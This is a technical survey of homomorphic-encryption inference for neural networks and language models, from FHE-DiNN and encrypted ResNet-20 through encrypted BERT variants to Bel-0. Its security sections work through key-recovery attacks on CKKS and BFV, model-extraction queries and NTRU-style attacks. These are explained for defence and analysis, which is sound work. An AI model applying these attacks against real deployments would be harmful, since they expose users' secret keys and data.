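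FHE-DiNN, built by Bourse, Minelli, Minihold and Paillier in 2018, keeps the computation on the server and combines the activation with bootstrapping. It uses TFHE, a scheme for small messages whose bootstrapping can apply a lookup table to the message while refreshing the ciphertext. For a 4-bit message, the table has 16 entries, and a table for ReLU would map −3 to 0 and leave 5 unchanged. FHE-DiNN uses such a table to compute the sign of each weighted sum. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units classified an encrypted digit in under 1.7 seconds with about 96% accuracy. Because every activation refreshes its ciphertext, extra layers take more time but don't require larger parameters.

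A lookup table needs no approximation interval and can represent any function, including one with jumps. Its main drawbacks are small messages and the lack of packing, since each bootstrapping normally handles one value. Zama reports that its first implementation took 53 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a 4-bit message, and that a graphics card now takes less than one millisecond. ResNet-20 has 188,416 activation inputs per image. Processing them one at a time would take 2.8 hours at 53 milliseconds each, or about three minutes at one millisecond each, not counting the weighted sums. CKKS is slower for a single value but refreshes thousands of slots at once.

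Larger messages need more elaborate TFHE methods. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) implements one such method on GPUs and uses it for the nonlinear functions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

### The first encrypted ResNet-20

Lee and colleagues kept the weights of an ordinary trained ResNet-20, used the composed approximation of ReLU described earlier, and bootstrapped twice for each ReLU.

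The network needs many bootstrappings because each channel of the image has its own ciphertext. Its 19 activation layers have 16, 32 or 64 channels each, for a total of 688 ciphertexts. Two bootstrappings per ciphertext would give 1,376, but the reported total is 1,149, so some ciphertexts must have needed fewer. That total includes 22 for a final softmax, which the server computes so that the client never sees the network's raw scores.

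One image took 14,694 seconds, or about four hours, on a machine with 112 processor cores and 512 GB of memory:

| Part of the computation | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| Convolutions | 34.3% |
| ReLU polynomials | 32.6% |
| Bootstrapping | 30.0% |
| Softmax | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 0.3% |

The encrypted network's accuracy of 90.67% is close to the 91.89% that the unencrypted network reached on 10,000 images, but it was measured on only 75 images and has a margin of error of 6.58 percentage points. Comparing both networks on the same 75 images is more informative. The encrypted network classified 68 correctly and the unencrypted network 67. They disagreed on one image, which the encrypted network happened to classify correctly.

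### Fewer ciphertexts and fewer bootstrappings

The packing in this first version wastes most of its slots, because a channel has at most 1,024 values and a ciphertext has 32,768 slots. Bootstrapping is faster when a ciphertext uses few slots, but refreshing hundreds of ciphertexts still takes a long time.

In 2022, a team with many of the same members introduced *multiplexed packing* in the system that Ao and Boddeti call MPCNN. It puts many channels into one ciphertext and fills the gaps that appear when the network shrinks an image. A convolution that halves the width and height leaves one useful value in every 2-by-2 block of slots. Multiplexed packing puts values from three other channels in the empty places:

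| | Before | | After | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of the block | channel 1 | empty | channel 1 | channel 2 |
| Bottom row of the block | empty | empty | channel 3 | channel 4 |

The widest layers of ResNet-20 have 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 values, so every layer now fits in one ciphertext. This, together with settings that leave 16 levels after each bootstrapping, reduces the number of bootstrappings from more than 1,000 to about one per activation layer. Processing an image took 2,271 seconds on a single processor thread in the 2022 paper, compared with 10,602 seconds on 64 threads in its predecessor. When the server processed many images in parallel, the time per image fell to 79 seconds.

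The same team ran ResNet-110 after fixing a problem that appears only in deep networks. Noise gives the values in CKKS slots a small imaginary part, even when the data is real. The ReLU polynomials can enlarge this part from layer to layer until the values diverge. The team removed it at each bootstrapping by averaging each value with its complex conjugate, since the average of $a + bi$ and $a - bi$ is $a$.

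AutoFHE, by Ao and Boddeti, further reduces the number of bootstrappings by choosing a different polynomial for each layer. In MPCNN, one convolution and one ReLU use all 16 levels. If two neighboring activations needed only 6 levels each instead of 14, both layers would fit in the same 16 levels and the server could skip a bootstrapping. A lower degree doesn't remove a bootstrapping if the next layer still doesn't fit, so the degrees and bootstrapping positions have to be chosen together.

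AutoFHE treats this as a search with two goals, high accuracy and few bootstrappings. The search returns a range of networks, from fast ones with low-degree polynomials to slower ones that stay close to the original, and retraining adjusts their weights. Ao and Boddeti report that inference on encrypted CIFAR images is 1.32 to 1.8 times faster than with high-degree polynomials throughout, and up to 2.56 percentage points more accurate than with low-degree ones. Unlike MPCNN, the method needs training data.

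Orion, a compiler that Ebel, Garimella and Reagen presented in 2025, automatically turns a network written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, into an encrypted program. It keeps the chosen activations and handles the packing and the bootstrappings. The best place to bootstrap depends on the number of ciphertexts as well as the remaining levels. If a layer's output fills four ciphertexts before pooling and one afterward, bootstrapping after the pooling takes about a quarter of the time. Operations are also faster at low levels, so it can help to refresh a ciphertext later or to restore fewer levels.

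Orion represents these choices as a graph. Each layer appears once for every level at which it could run, and each connection has an estimated time, including any bootstrapping. The fastest plan is the shortest path from the input to the output. Orion also changed multiplexed packing so that a convolution that shrinks the image no longer needs a masking step that uses an extra level. It ran ResNet-20 2.38 times faster than the best earlier system in its comparison. It also handled ResNet-50 on ImageNet and an object detector with 139 million parameters, which would be hard to lay out by hand.

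### New functions in transformers

A transformer, the usual type of language model, represents each token of its text as a list of numbers. In its *attention* step, it computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model uses them to average the values:

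$$\text{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

A convolutional network multiplies encrypted data by known weights, but attention has to multiply encrypted matrices by each other because queries and keys both come from the client's data. BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model that many encrypted systems use as a test, has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention scores. For 128 tokens, each layer has 12 × 128 × 128 = 196,608 scores, which fill six ciphertexts with 32,768 slots each.

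Softmax is difficult because exponentials cover a huge range. A score of 20 becomes about 485 million, while a score of −20 becomes about 0.000000002. The division is also difficult because the server must divide by an encrypted number.

*Layer normalization* resembles batch normalization but is much harder to compute under encryption. It subtracts the mean of a token's own values and divides by their standard deviation. Both depend on the input, so they cannot be merged into the model's weights, and the server must approximate one divided by a square root. Many transformers also use GELU, discussed earlier.

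Some early systems avoided these functions. According to *THOR*, by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, THE-X replaced some of them with simpler operations and sent ReLU computations to the client, a step that revealed intermediate comparisons. The client still does a little of the work in later systems. The tutorial by Lim and colleagues says that research on private language models generally assumes the client splits its text into tokens and looks up their embeddings before encrypting them.

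### Three versions of BERT

THOR computes softmax over a wide range by starting with smaller scores. It uses the fact that squaring the results and normalizing them again doubles the original scores:

$$\text{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\text{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \text{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

Take the scores 4 and 0. Dividing them by 4 gives 1 and 0, which are small enough for a low-degree approximation of the exponential:

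| Step | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Square and normalize | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Square and normalize | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The last row is the softmax of 4 and 0. Because the weights always add up to 1, no intermediate value becomes too large. The final softmax in the encrypted ResNet-20 also used repeated squaring, but it normalized only once, at the end, so its exponentials could add up to nearly 10,000.

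Each normalization needs a division. THOR uses *Goldschmidt's method*, which builds the inverse of a number $a$ between 0 and 2 from multiplications:

$$\frac{1}{a} = \bigl(1 + (1-a)\bigr)\bigl(1 + (1-a)^2\bigr)\bigl(1 + (1-a)^4\bigr)\cdots$$

For $a = 0.5$, the running product of the first four factors is 1.5, 1.875, 1.992 and 1.99997, approaching the correct answer of 2. For $a = 0.01$, the correct answer is 100, but four factors give only 14.9 and eight give 92.4. Moon and colleagues speed up convergence by adjusting a scaling factor during the computation. They use a similar method for the inverse square root in layer normalization, and compose two low-degree polynomials for GELU.

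Moon and colleagues also reduced the work in the matrix multiplications. THOR packs 16 diagonals from each of BERT's 12 sets of attention scores into one ciphertext, filling 24,576 of its 32,768 slots. This cut key switches in the linear layers of the attention step by a factor of up to 14.5 compared with an earlier system. Processing one 128-token input took 10.43 minutes on a single graphics card. They report accuracy comparable to the original model's on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

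Park, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Powerformer*, removed the divisions. They replaced softmax with

$$\frac{(x_i + c)^p}{R},$$

where $R$ is a constant from training, based on the largest denominator in a batch. Suppose $c = 3$, $p = 2$ and $R = 74$. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.66, 0.22 and 0.12, which add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.34, 0.22 and 0.12, which add up to only 0.68. The attention weights therefore no longer form exact proportions, and the model has to learn to work with them. Powerformer treats layer normalization similarly, dividing by a stored constant instead of each token's own standard deviation.

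The model learns this through distillation from the original BERT. Training was unstable at first because a few values escaped normalization and grew very large. Park and colleagues added a penalty on such values and made the stored constant slightly more conservative. They report no loss of accuracy. As in the image networks of Garimella and colleagues, stored constants can fail on inputs unlike those seen in training. With the constants above, for example, scores of 6, 1 and 0 would produce weights that add up to 1.43.

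Powerformer also has a faster GELU. An earlier system divided the function into four regions and used three approximate sign functions to select the right one. Park and colleagues use one composed polynomial, whose last step turns the approximate sign function into the smoother curve GELU needs. Composing polynomials of degrees 5, 5, 5 and 7 achieves an error of $2^{-10}$ and takes 12 levels, compared with 20 for each of the earlier system's three sign functions. The whole model ran in 5.74 minutes, 45% less time than THOR took in the same environment.

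*Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) cut the time to 100.5 seconds for 128 tokens on a single graphics card. Its main change is a packing method that lets it multiply several encrypted matrices together at the lowest possible depth and that fits the separate sets of attention scores. It also stabilizes softmax in a new way, by subtracting a statistical estimate of the largest score. Ordinary programs subtract the largest score itself, which keeps the exponentials small without changing the result, but finding a maximum under encryption takes many levels.

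| System | Time for BERT-base | Softmax and layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| THOR | 10.43 minutes | Closely approximated |
| Powerformer | 5.74 minutes | Replaced, with retraining |
| Tricycle | 1.68 minutes | Softmax stabilized with an estimated maximum |

Tricycle's reported speedups of 6 and 3.4 times match the ratios of these published times. If the graphics cards or software libraries differed, the ratios do not isolate the effect of the new packing. *MOAI*, which also reduces rotations, took 52.8% less time than THOR and 55.7% less than Powerformer. Its reported time of 2.36 minutes per input is an average over a batch, so one client could wait longer.

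These systems read a text once and classify it. A chatbot has to run its model again for every new token, so even at 100 seconds per run, a 100-token answer would take almost three hours. *EncryptedLLM* ran a single pass through GPT-2, a text-generating model, more than 200 times faster on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor.

### Google's compiler and its four models

By late 2026, some small models ran in seconds without special hardware. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, describes four trained models that HEIR, Google's compiler, can turn into encrypted programs. On a single processor thread, they took:

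| Model | Time for one encrypted input |
|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector with three layers | 2 seconds |
| Network anomaly detector made of several small networks | 30 seconds |
| Recommendation model adapted for encryption | 5 minutes |
| Convolutional network with ten layers | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector has layers of 128, 64 and 2 units with sigmoid activations. All 82 of its input features fit in one ciphertext, and its first weighted sum takes 1.2 of the 2 seconds that a prediction takes. Encryption reduces its precision by about two bits. The same prediction takes about 0.5 milliseconds without encryption, so encryption makes it roughly 4,000 times slower. Kun notes that the 2 seconds don't include the network connection, creating and uploading keys, or some preparation that the server does once for each model.

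Graphics cards can narrow the gap. Kun reports that colleagues ran the recommendation model in about 500 milliseconds on one card, compared with 10 milliseconds for an unencrypted run on an ordinary processor. That is a 50-fold slowdown, though the two runs used different hardware. Preparing a model for HEIR still takes manual work, and balancing precision against speed requires expertise in encryption.

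### Bel-0

On November 30, 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, an encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. The open-source Llama 3 implementation described earlier, also from 2026, ran a model of this size end to end too, so Bel-0's clearer advance is in speed.

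Bel-0 runs on eight Nvidia B200 graphics cards. De Poorter rounds its speed to two tokens per second, while Belfort's *Current limitations* gives 1.7. At the lower rate, each token takes about 0.59 seconds, or 18 milliseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports a 4.8-second wait for the first token, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Bel-0 is roughly 70 times slower than the same model without encryption. The fastest academic prototype in his comparison, Sylph, generated 0.083 tokens per second.

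According to Faisal, Bel-0 uses CKKS at 128-bit security and keeps the model's original weights. It therefore can't use Powerformer's approach, in which retraining lets the model adapt to simpler functions. Bel-0 has to closely match the functions Llama was trained with: softmax, the SiLU activation, and a simpler form of layer normalization that skips the mean and divides by the root mean square.

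In a test with 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model 0.028% of the time, or about 85 times, so at least 915 of the 1,000 answers contained no difference. This is good evidence that its approximations are accurate on ordinary prompts, but weaker evidence that they are accurate on rare inputs that push activations outside their usual ranges.

The server also chooses each next token under encryption, so it can continue without the client's help. It stores the encrypted attention keys and values of all earlier tokens for reuse. This store grows with every token and has to stay in the graphics cards' memory. Belfort therefore limits a prompt to 128 tokens and the prompt and answer together to 513. A longer context would require splitting the store across several ciphertexts and retuning the precision of the computation.

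The preview handles one request at a time. A request with a 100-token answer uses about 1.4 MB of network traffic, far less than the 367.5 MB upload in CryptoNets, but the evaluation keys take up about 45 GB for each secret key. All users share one key, so the preview is suitable only for test data.

Its price is less certain. Faisal reports 2,800 tokens per dollar, compared with 5.6 million for the unencrypted model, and describes this as a cost more than 600 times higher, but the two figures differ by a factor of 2,000. Belfort presents the 2,800 as an estimate for a future version in which several users share one B200, so the current preview must cost more per token.

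### Which systems are still leveled

CryptoNets, LoLa, the certified networks of Kern and colleagues, and the ResNet-20 of Chielle and colleagues with quadratic activations are all leveled in Gentry's strict sense, meaning that their depth limit is fixed in advance. Kun says that the fraud detector, one of HEIR's four models, is small enough to need no bootstrapping, which suggests that at least some of the three larger models do need it.

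TFHE can also be used with parameters chosen in advance and no bootstrapping. Lee and colleagues point out that Lou and Jiang did this in their 2019 system, the most successful encrypted network built on TFHE at the time.

MPCNN, AutoFHE and the encrypted ResNets of Lee and colleagues are not leveled in this sense. Neither are the encrypted versions of BERT or Bel-0, which bootstraps in each of its 32 layers. Orion can produce leveled or bootstrapped programs, depending on the network. With bootstrapping, the same parameters can work for a network of almost any depth, as long as the added errors stay small.

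The server still has a fixed number of levels between two bootstrappings. Methods that save levels in shallow networks, such as merging batch normalization into a convolution or folding a coefficient into the next layer, therefore remain useful in deep ones.

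## What the encryption protects and what it leaves exposed

Encrypted inference keeps the client's data secret from the server that processes it. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues say that the cloud service learns nothing about the raw data or the prediction. Kun extends this claim to every intermediate value, provided nobody has broken the cryptography.

Cryptographers define this secrecy with a guessing game called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker chooses two inputs, such as X-rays of a healthy tooth and a decayed one. The client picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no feasible attack guesses noticeably better than chance. BFV and CKKS meet this standard if ring learning with errors is hard and if publishing the evaluation keys is safe, the second of which is the circular security assumption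 mentioned earlier. A server that follows the protocol works only with ciphertexts and public keys, so it learns nothing about the input or the answer from running the network.

Belfort notes that encryption does not hide a request's arrival time, size or source network address from the server. The client's own software has access to the data before encryption and holds the secret key, so the client has to trust it.

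### Servers that break the rules

Homomorphic encryption does not prove that the server ran the right model. Belfort acknowledges that a server could run a different model and return a valid ciphertext. It could even skip the network and encrypt "healthy" with the dentist's public key. Belfort adds that conventional cloud AI services don't offer such proof either.

The dentist can catch some cheating by mixing in X-rays with known diagnoses, because the server cannot distinguish them from real queries. If the server returns wrong answers to a tenth of all queries, the dentist will catch it with 20 tests about 88% of the time. The server could still pass if it substituted a model that requires less computation but answers the test cases correctly.

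A dishonest server can also try to recover the secret key. According to *CKKS security*, a note on homomorphic encryption libraries, decrypting invalid ciphertexts for an attacker would typically expose the key. The server may not need to see the decrypted value. In the earlier BFV example, an encryption of 3 contained 3,020, and decryption rounded to the nearest thousand. A server that makes this ciphertext itself with the public key knows the message but not the noise, which is 20. If it adds 479 and returns the result as an answer, the client gets 3,499, which still decrypts to 3. If it adds 480, the client gets 3,500, which rounds up and decrypts to 4. If the client complains or resends its query only in the second case, the server can work out that the noise is 20.

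The server can solve for the key with ordinary algebra once it has the noise in enough coefficients. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) is about such attacks on CKKS. Accidental overflow, by contrast, makes an answer useless but does not by itself expose the data.

### What the client can learn about the model

The encryption gives the model's owner little protection from the client, who can decrypt every answer. In the photograph classifier of Brutzkus and colleagues, the client computes 4,096 features, and the server returns a weighted sum of them plus a constant for each of 101 categories. If the client sends all zeros, the answers are the constants. If it sends a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, subtracting the constants from the answers gives that feature's weight in every category. After 4,097 queries, which take about 11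 minutes at 0.16 seconds each, the client has the entire part of the model that runs on encrypted data.

An unencrypted service that returns raw scores has the same weakness, but its owner can look for suspicious queries. The owner of an encrypted service can only limit the number of queries or return less information, such as only the top category, which takes many levels to pick out under encryption. Networks with activations are harder to copy because their answers are not simple sums of the weights.

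The noise in an answer can reveal more than the answer itself. Suppose the server computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with secret weights 2 and 5. The client sends 1 and 1, encrypted in the toy BFV scheme as 1,020 and 1,010. The server returns

$$2 \times 1{,}020 + 5 \times 1{,}010 = 7{,}090.$$

The client learns from the 7 that the weights add up to 7. It also knows its own noise values, 20 and 10, so the remaining 90 gives it a second equation, $20w_1 + 10w_2 = 90$. It can then solve for both weights after a single query. The server can prevent this by adding a large random error before it replies, but this requires spare room in the modulus.

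The encryption parameters also reveal part of the model's design. A client that prepares a chain with five levels knows the network is no deeper than that. When a compiler such as CHET selects rotation keys for exactly the distances the network uses, the set of keys partly reveals layer sizes and packing. The owner can hide these details by requesting extra levels and a standard set of keys, but this slows computation. With bootstrapping, the parameters no longer limit the depth, although the response time still gives some indication of it.

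### How a shared answer can reveal a CKKS key

An honest client using CKKS can also expose its secret key by sharing a decrypted result. CKKS leaves noise in the result, whereas BFV normally rounds it away during decryption. Li and Micciancio showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021) that this noise can be enough to recover the key.

If $d$ is the decrypted polynomial, including its noise, then

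$$c_0 + c_1s = d \pmod Q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = c_1^{-1}(d - c_0) \pmod Q,$$

whenever $c_1$ has an inverse. An attacker who has the ciphertext and the decrypted result knows everything on the right-hand side. The noise protected the key only while it was unknown. In the earlier example with secrets 2 and 5, anyone who learns the errors of 1 and −1 can subtract them and solve the original equations.

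In practice, the client shares slot values instead of the polynomial $d$, so the attacker first has to convert them back. This works directly if the rounding errors are small enough to recover every coefficient exactly. Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four libraries, HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, using computations of variances, logistic functions and exponentials. With $N = 65{,}536$ and a modulus of about 350 bits, the estimated security was well above 256 bits. The attack still recovered the key in all 100 runs for most settings, taking between a few seconds and a minute per run on a desktop processor. It failed in some settings that combined large values with large scales, because rounding errors prevented exact recovery. Li and Micciancio consider those settings insecure too, because a slower lattice attack should work in theory, though they did not run it.

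A larger $N$ does not help, since the attack does not require solving the learning with errors problem. The ordinary security definition does not cover the attack because the attacker in that definition sees no decrypted results. For an exact scheme, this makes no difference, because an attacker who knows the input and the function can compute the answer anyway. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA<sup>D</sup>, in which the attacker also sees decryptions of results whose exact values it already knows.

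The dentist is safe from this attack as long as the decrypted scores stay in the office. The danger is greater when several hospitals pool records under one key and give a researcher the decrypted statistics. A researcher who also has the ciphertext could use a single average to expose every hospital's records. Sharing only a predicted category reveals far less, because the tested attack used full-precision values from all the slots.

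### How much noise is enough

The main countermeasure is *noise flooding*, in which the client adds fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) describes the idea behind the security proof, which is to compare noise centered on the approximate CKKS result with the same noise centered on the exact result. If the noise is wide enough, an attacker cannot tell the two apart, so the shared value reveals almost nothing beyond the exact result.

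Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, worked out the necessary width. If $B$ bounds the worst-case noise in the result and the client shares $k$ results, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{24kN}\; 2^{\nu/2}\, B$$

is enough. Here $\nu$ sets how little an attacker can gain from the shared values, even with unlimited computing power. With $\nu = 128$, this adds about 75 bits of noise, while $\nu = 64$ reduces the amount to about 45. They also proved that substantially less noise would be insecure.

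Even 45 bits of flooding uses about as much of the modulus as one extra level. In the earlier example, errors took up 16 bits of a 38-bit scale, leaving 22 bits of precision. Flooding would raise the noise to about 61 bits, so the final result would need an 83-bit scale to keep the same precision.

Library developers therefore tried to replace the worst-case bound with an estimate of typical noise. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024), in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, broke this approach by repeatedly adding a ciphertext to itself. An average-case estimate treats the errors as independent, so that some cancel out. Here they are identical, and none do:

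| Doublings | Copies added together | Estimated noise growth | Actual noise growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1,024 times | About 1 million times |
| 57 | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 380 million times | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ times |

Suppose an encryption of zero has noise 3 and the attacker adds together a million copies of it. If the client adds flooding noise of 10,000, the shared result is 3,010,000. Dividing by a million gives 3.01, which rounds to 3. Guo and colleagues doubled the ciphertext 57 times and recovered the key from one shared result in all 100 trials against OpenFHE with $\nu = 30$. Increasing $\nu$ only forces the attacker to double the ciphertext a few more times.

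Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) replied that the attack relied on misusing the library, because the parameters were meant for a different computation from the one that ran. They argued that users should declare their application in advance and receive a guarantee for that application only. Guo and colleagues had said their main test used the same computation in both steps, so the two sides disagree about what counts as the same computation. Micciancio, who helped discover the original attack, co-wrote the reply.

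The narrower guarantee suits neural networks, whose operations are fixed in advance. But it depends on the server running the declared network, which the client cannot check. A client that sends full-precision results back to the server is therefore safer with a worst-case bound that covers every computation the server could run.

BFV needs similar care. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), cryptographers believed until recently that exact schemes such as BFV were immune, but researchers then recovered keys from several mainstream libraries. If an attacker can push the noise past its limit, the error in the rounded answer reveals the noise. A reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks* attributes the problem to how users describe a computation. Doubling a value ten times takes ten additions, but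 the noise grows as if there were 1,024, and the library's settings had no way to express the difference.

Some users rule out sharing decrypted results. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default CKKS mode for its demonstrations and claims no protection for decrypted results shared with someone who has the ciphertexts.

### The scheme behind CryptoNets

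CryptoNets used YASHE′, a practical variant of YASHE whose security requires a stronger assumption than ring learning with errors. Its public key is essentially a ratio $g/f$ modulo $Q$, where $f$ and $g$ are secret polynomials with small coefficients. Recovering them from the key is a version of the *NTRU problem*, named after an encryption scheme from the 1990s.

In 2016, Albrecht, Bai and Ducas, and independently Cheon, Jeong and Lee, published attacks that exploit a large $Q$. One version multiplies each polynomial by a copy of itself with $x$ replaced by $-x$. For example,

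$$(1 + 2x)(1 - 2x) = 1 - 4x^2.$$

The odd powers cancel, so the new polynomial has half as many coefficients. An attacker who applies this to the public key gets a similar problem with half the unknowns. The secret coefficients get larger, here from 2 to 4, but they are still easy to distinguish from random numbers if $Q$ is large enough. Kirchner and Fouque improved the method in 2017 and broke several concrete YASHE settings.

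The original NTRU encryption scheme is safe from these attacks because its $Q$ is small, but homomorphic encryption needs a large one. Ducas and van Woerden estimated in 2021 that the weakness begins when $Q$ reaches about $0.004N^{2.484}$. For $N = 4{,}096$, that threshold is a 22-bit number, while CryptoNets used a 191-bit $Q$.

The parameters would be too weak even without this flaw, because the 191-bit modulus is far above the current 106-bit limit. Security is roughly inversely proportional to the modulus's bit length, so these parameters would give only about 70-bit security under ring learning with errors, and the NTRU attacks can only lower it. Microsoft's SEAL library, which CryptoNets used, later replaced YASHE′ with BFV. CryptoNets' method also works with BFV, so the weakness affects its original security and timings more than its design.

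AI systems have also begun to find attacks on lattice schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves the key strength of the signature scheme HAWK, which its Claude Mythos Preview model found while working with a researcher. HAWK relies on the *lattice isomorphism problem*, in which an attacker must recognize a disguised simple grid. BFV and CKKS instead rely on the difficulty of removing errors from equations, so an attack on HAWK's problem does not directly break them. A faster general method for finding short lattice vectors would weaken all three schemes.

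### One key for every Bel-0 user

Even a sound scheme gives no secrecy if other people have the key. When announcing Bel-0, De Poorter wrote that "only the user holds the key to read the answer", so that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see it. The public preview does not work this way, because all its users share one key. Belfort's documentation includes the seed used to generate that key, so anyone can recreate it and decrypt any preview ciphertext they obtain. Belfort could decrypt all of them, because its server receives every preview ciphertext.

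The preview is not private enough for real sensitive data. Its front page warns users not to submit any, even though it also invites them to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests medical and financial questions.

Belfort says it chose a shared key to keep the preview simple. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to have future users generate keys on their own devices. Each user would then have to upload a full set of evaluation keys once, which would take an hour at 100 megabits per second.
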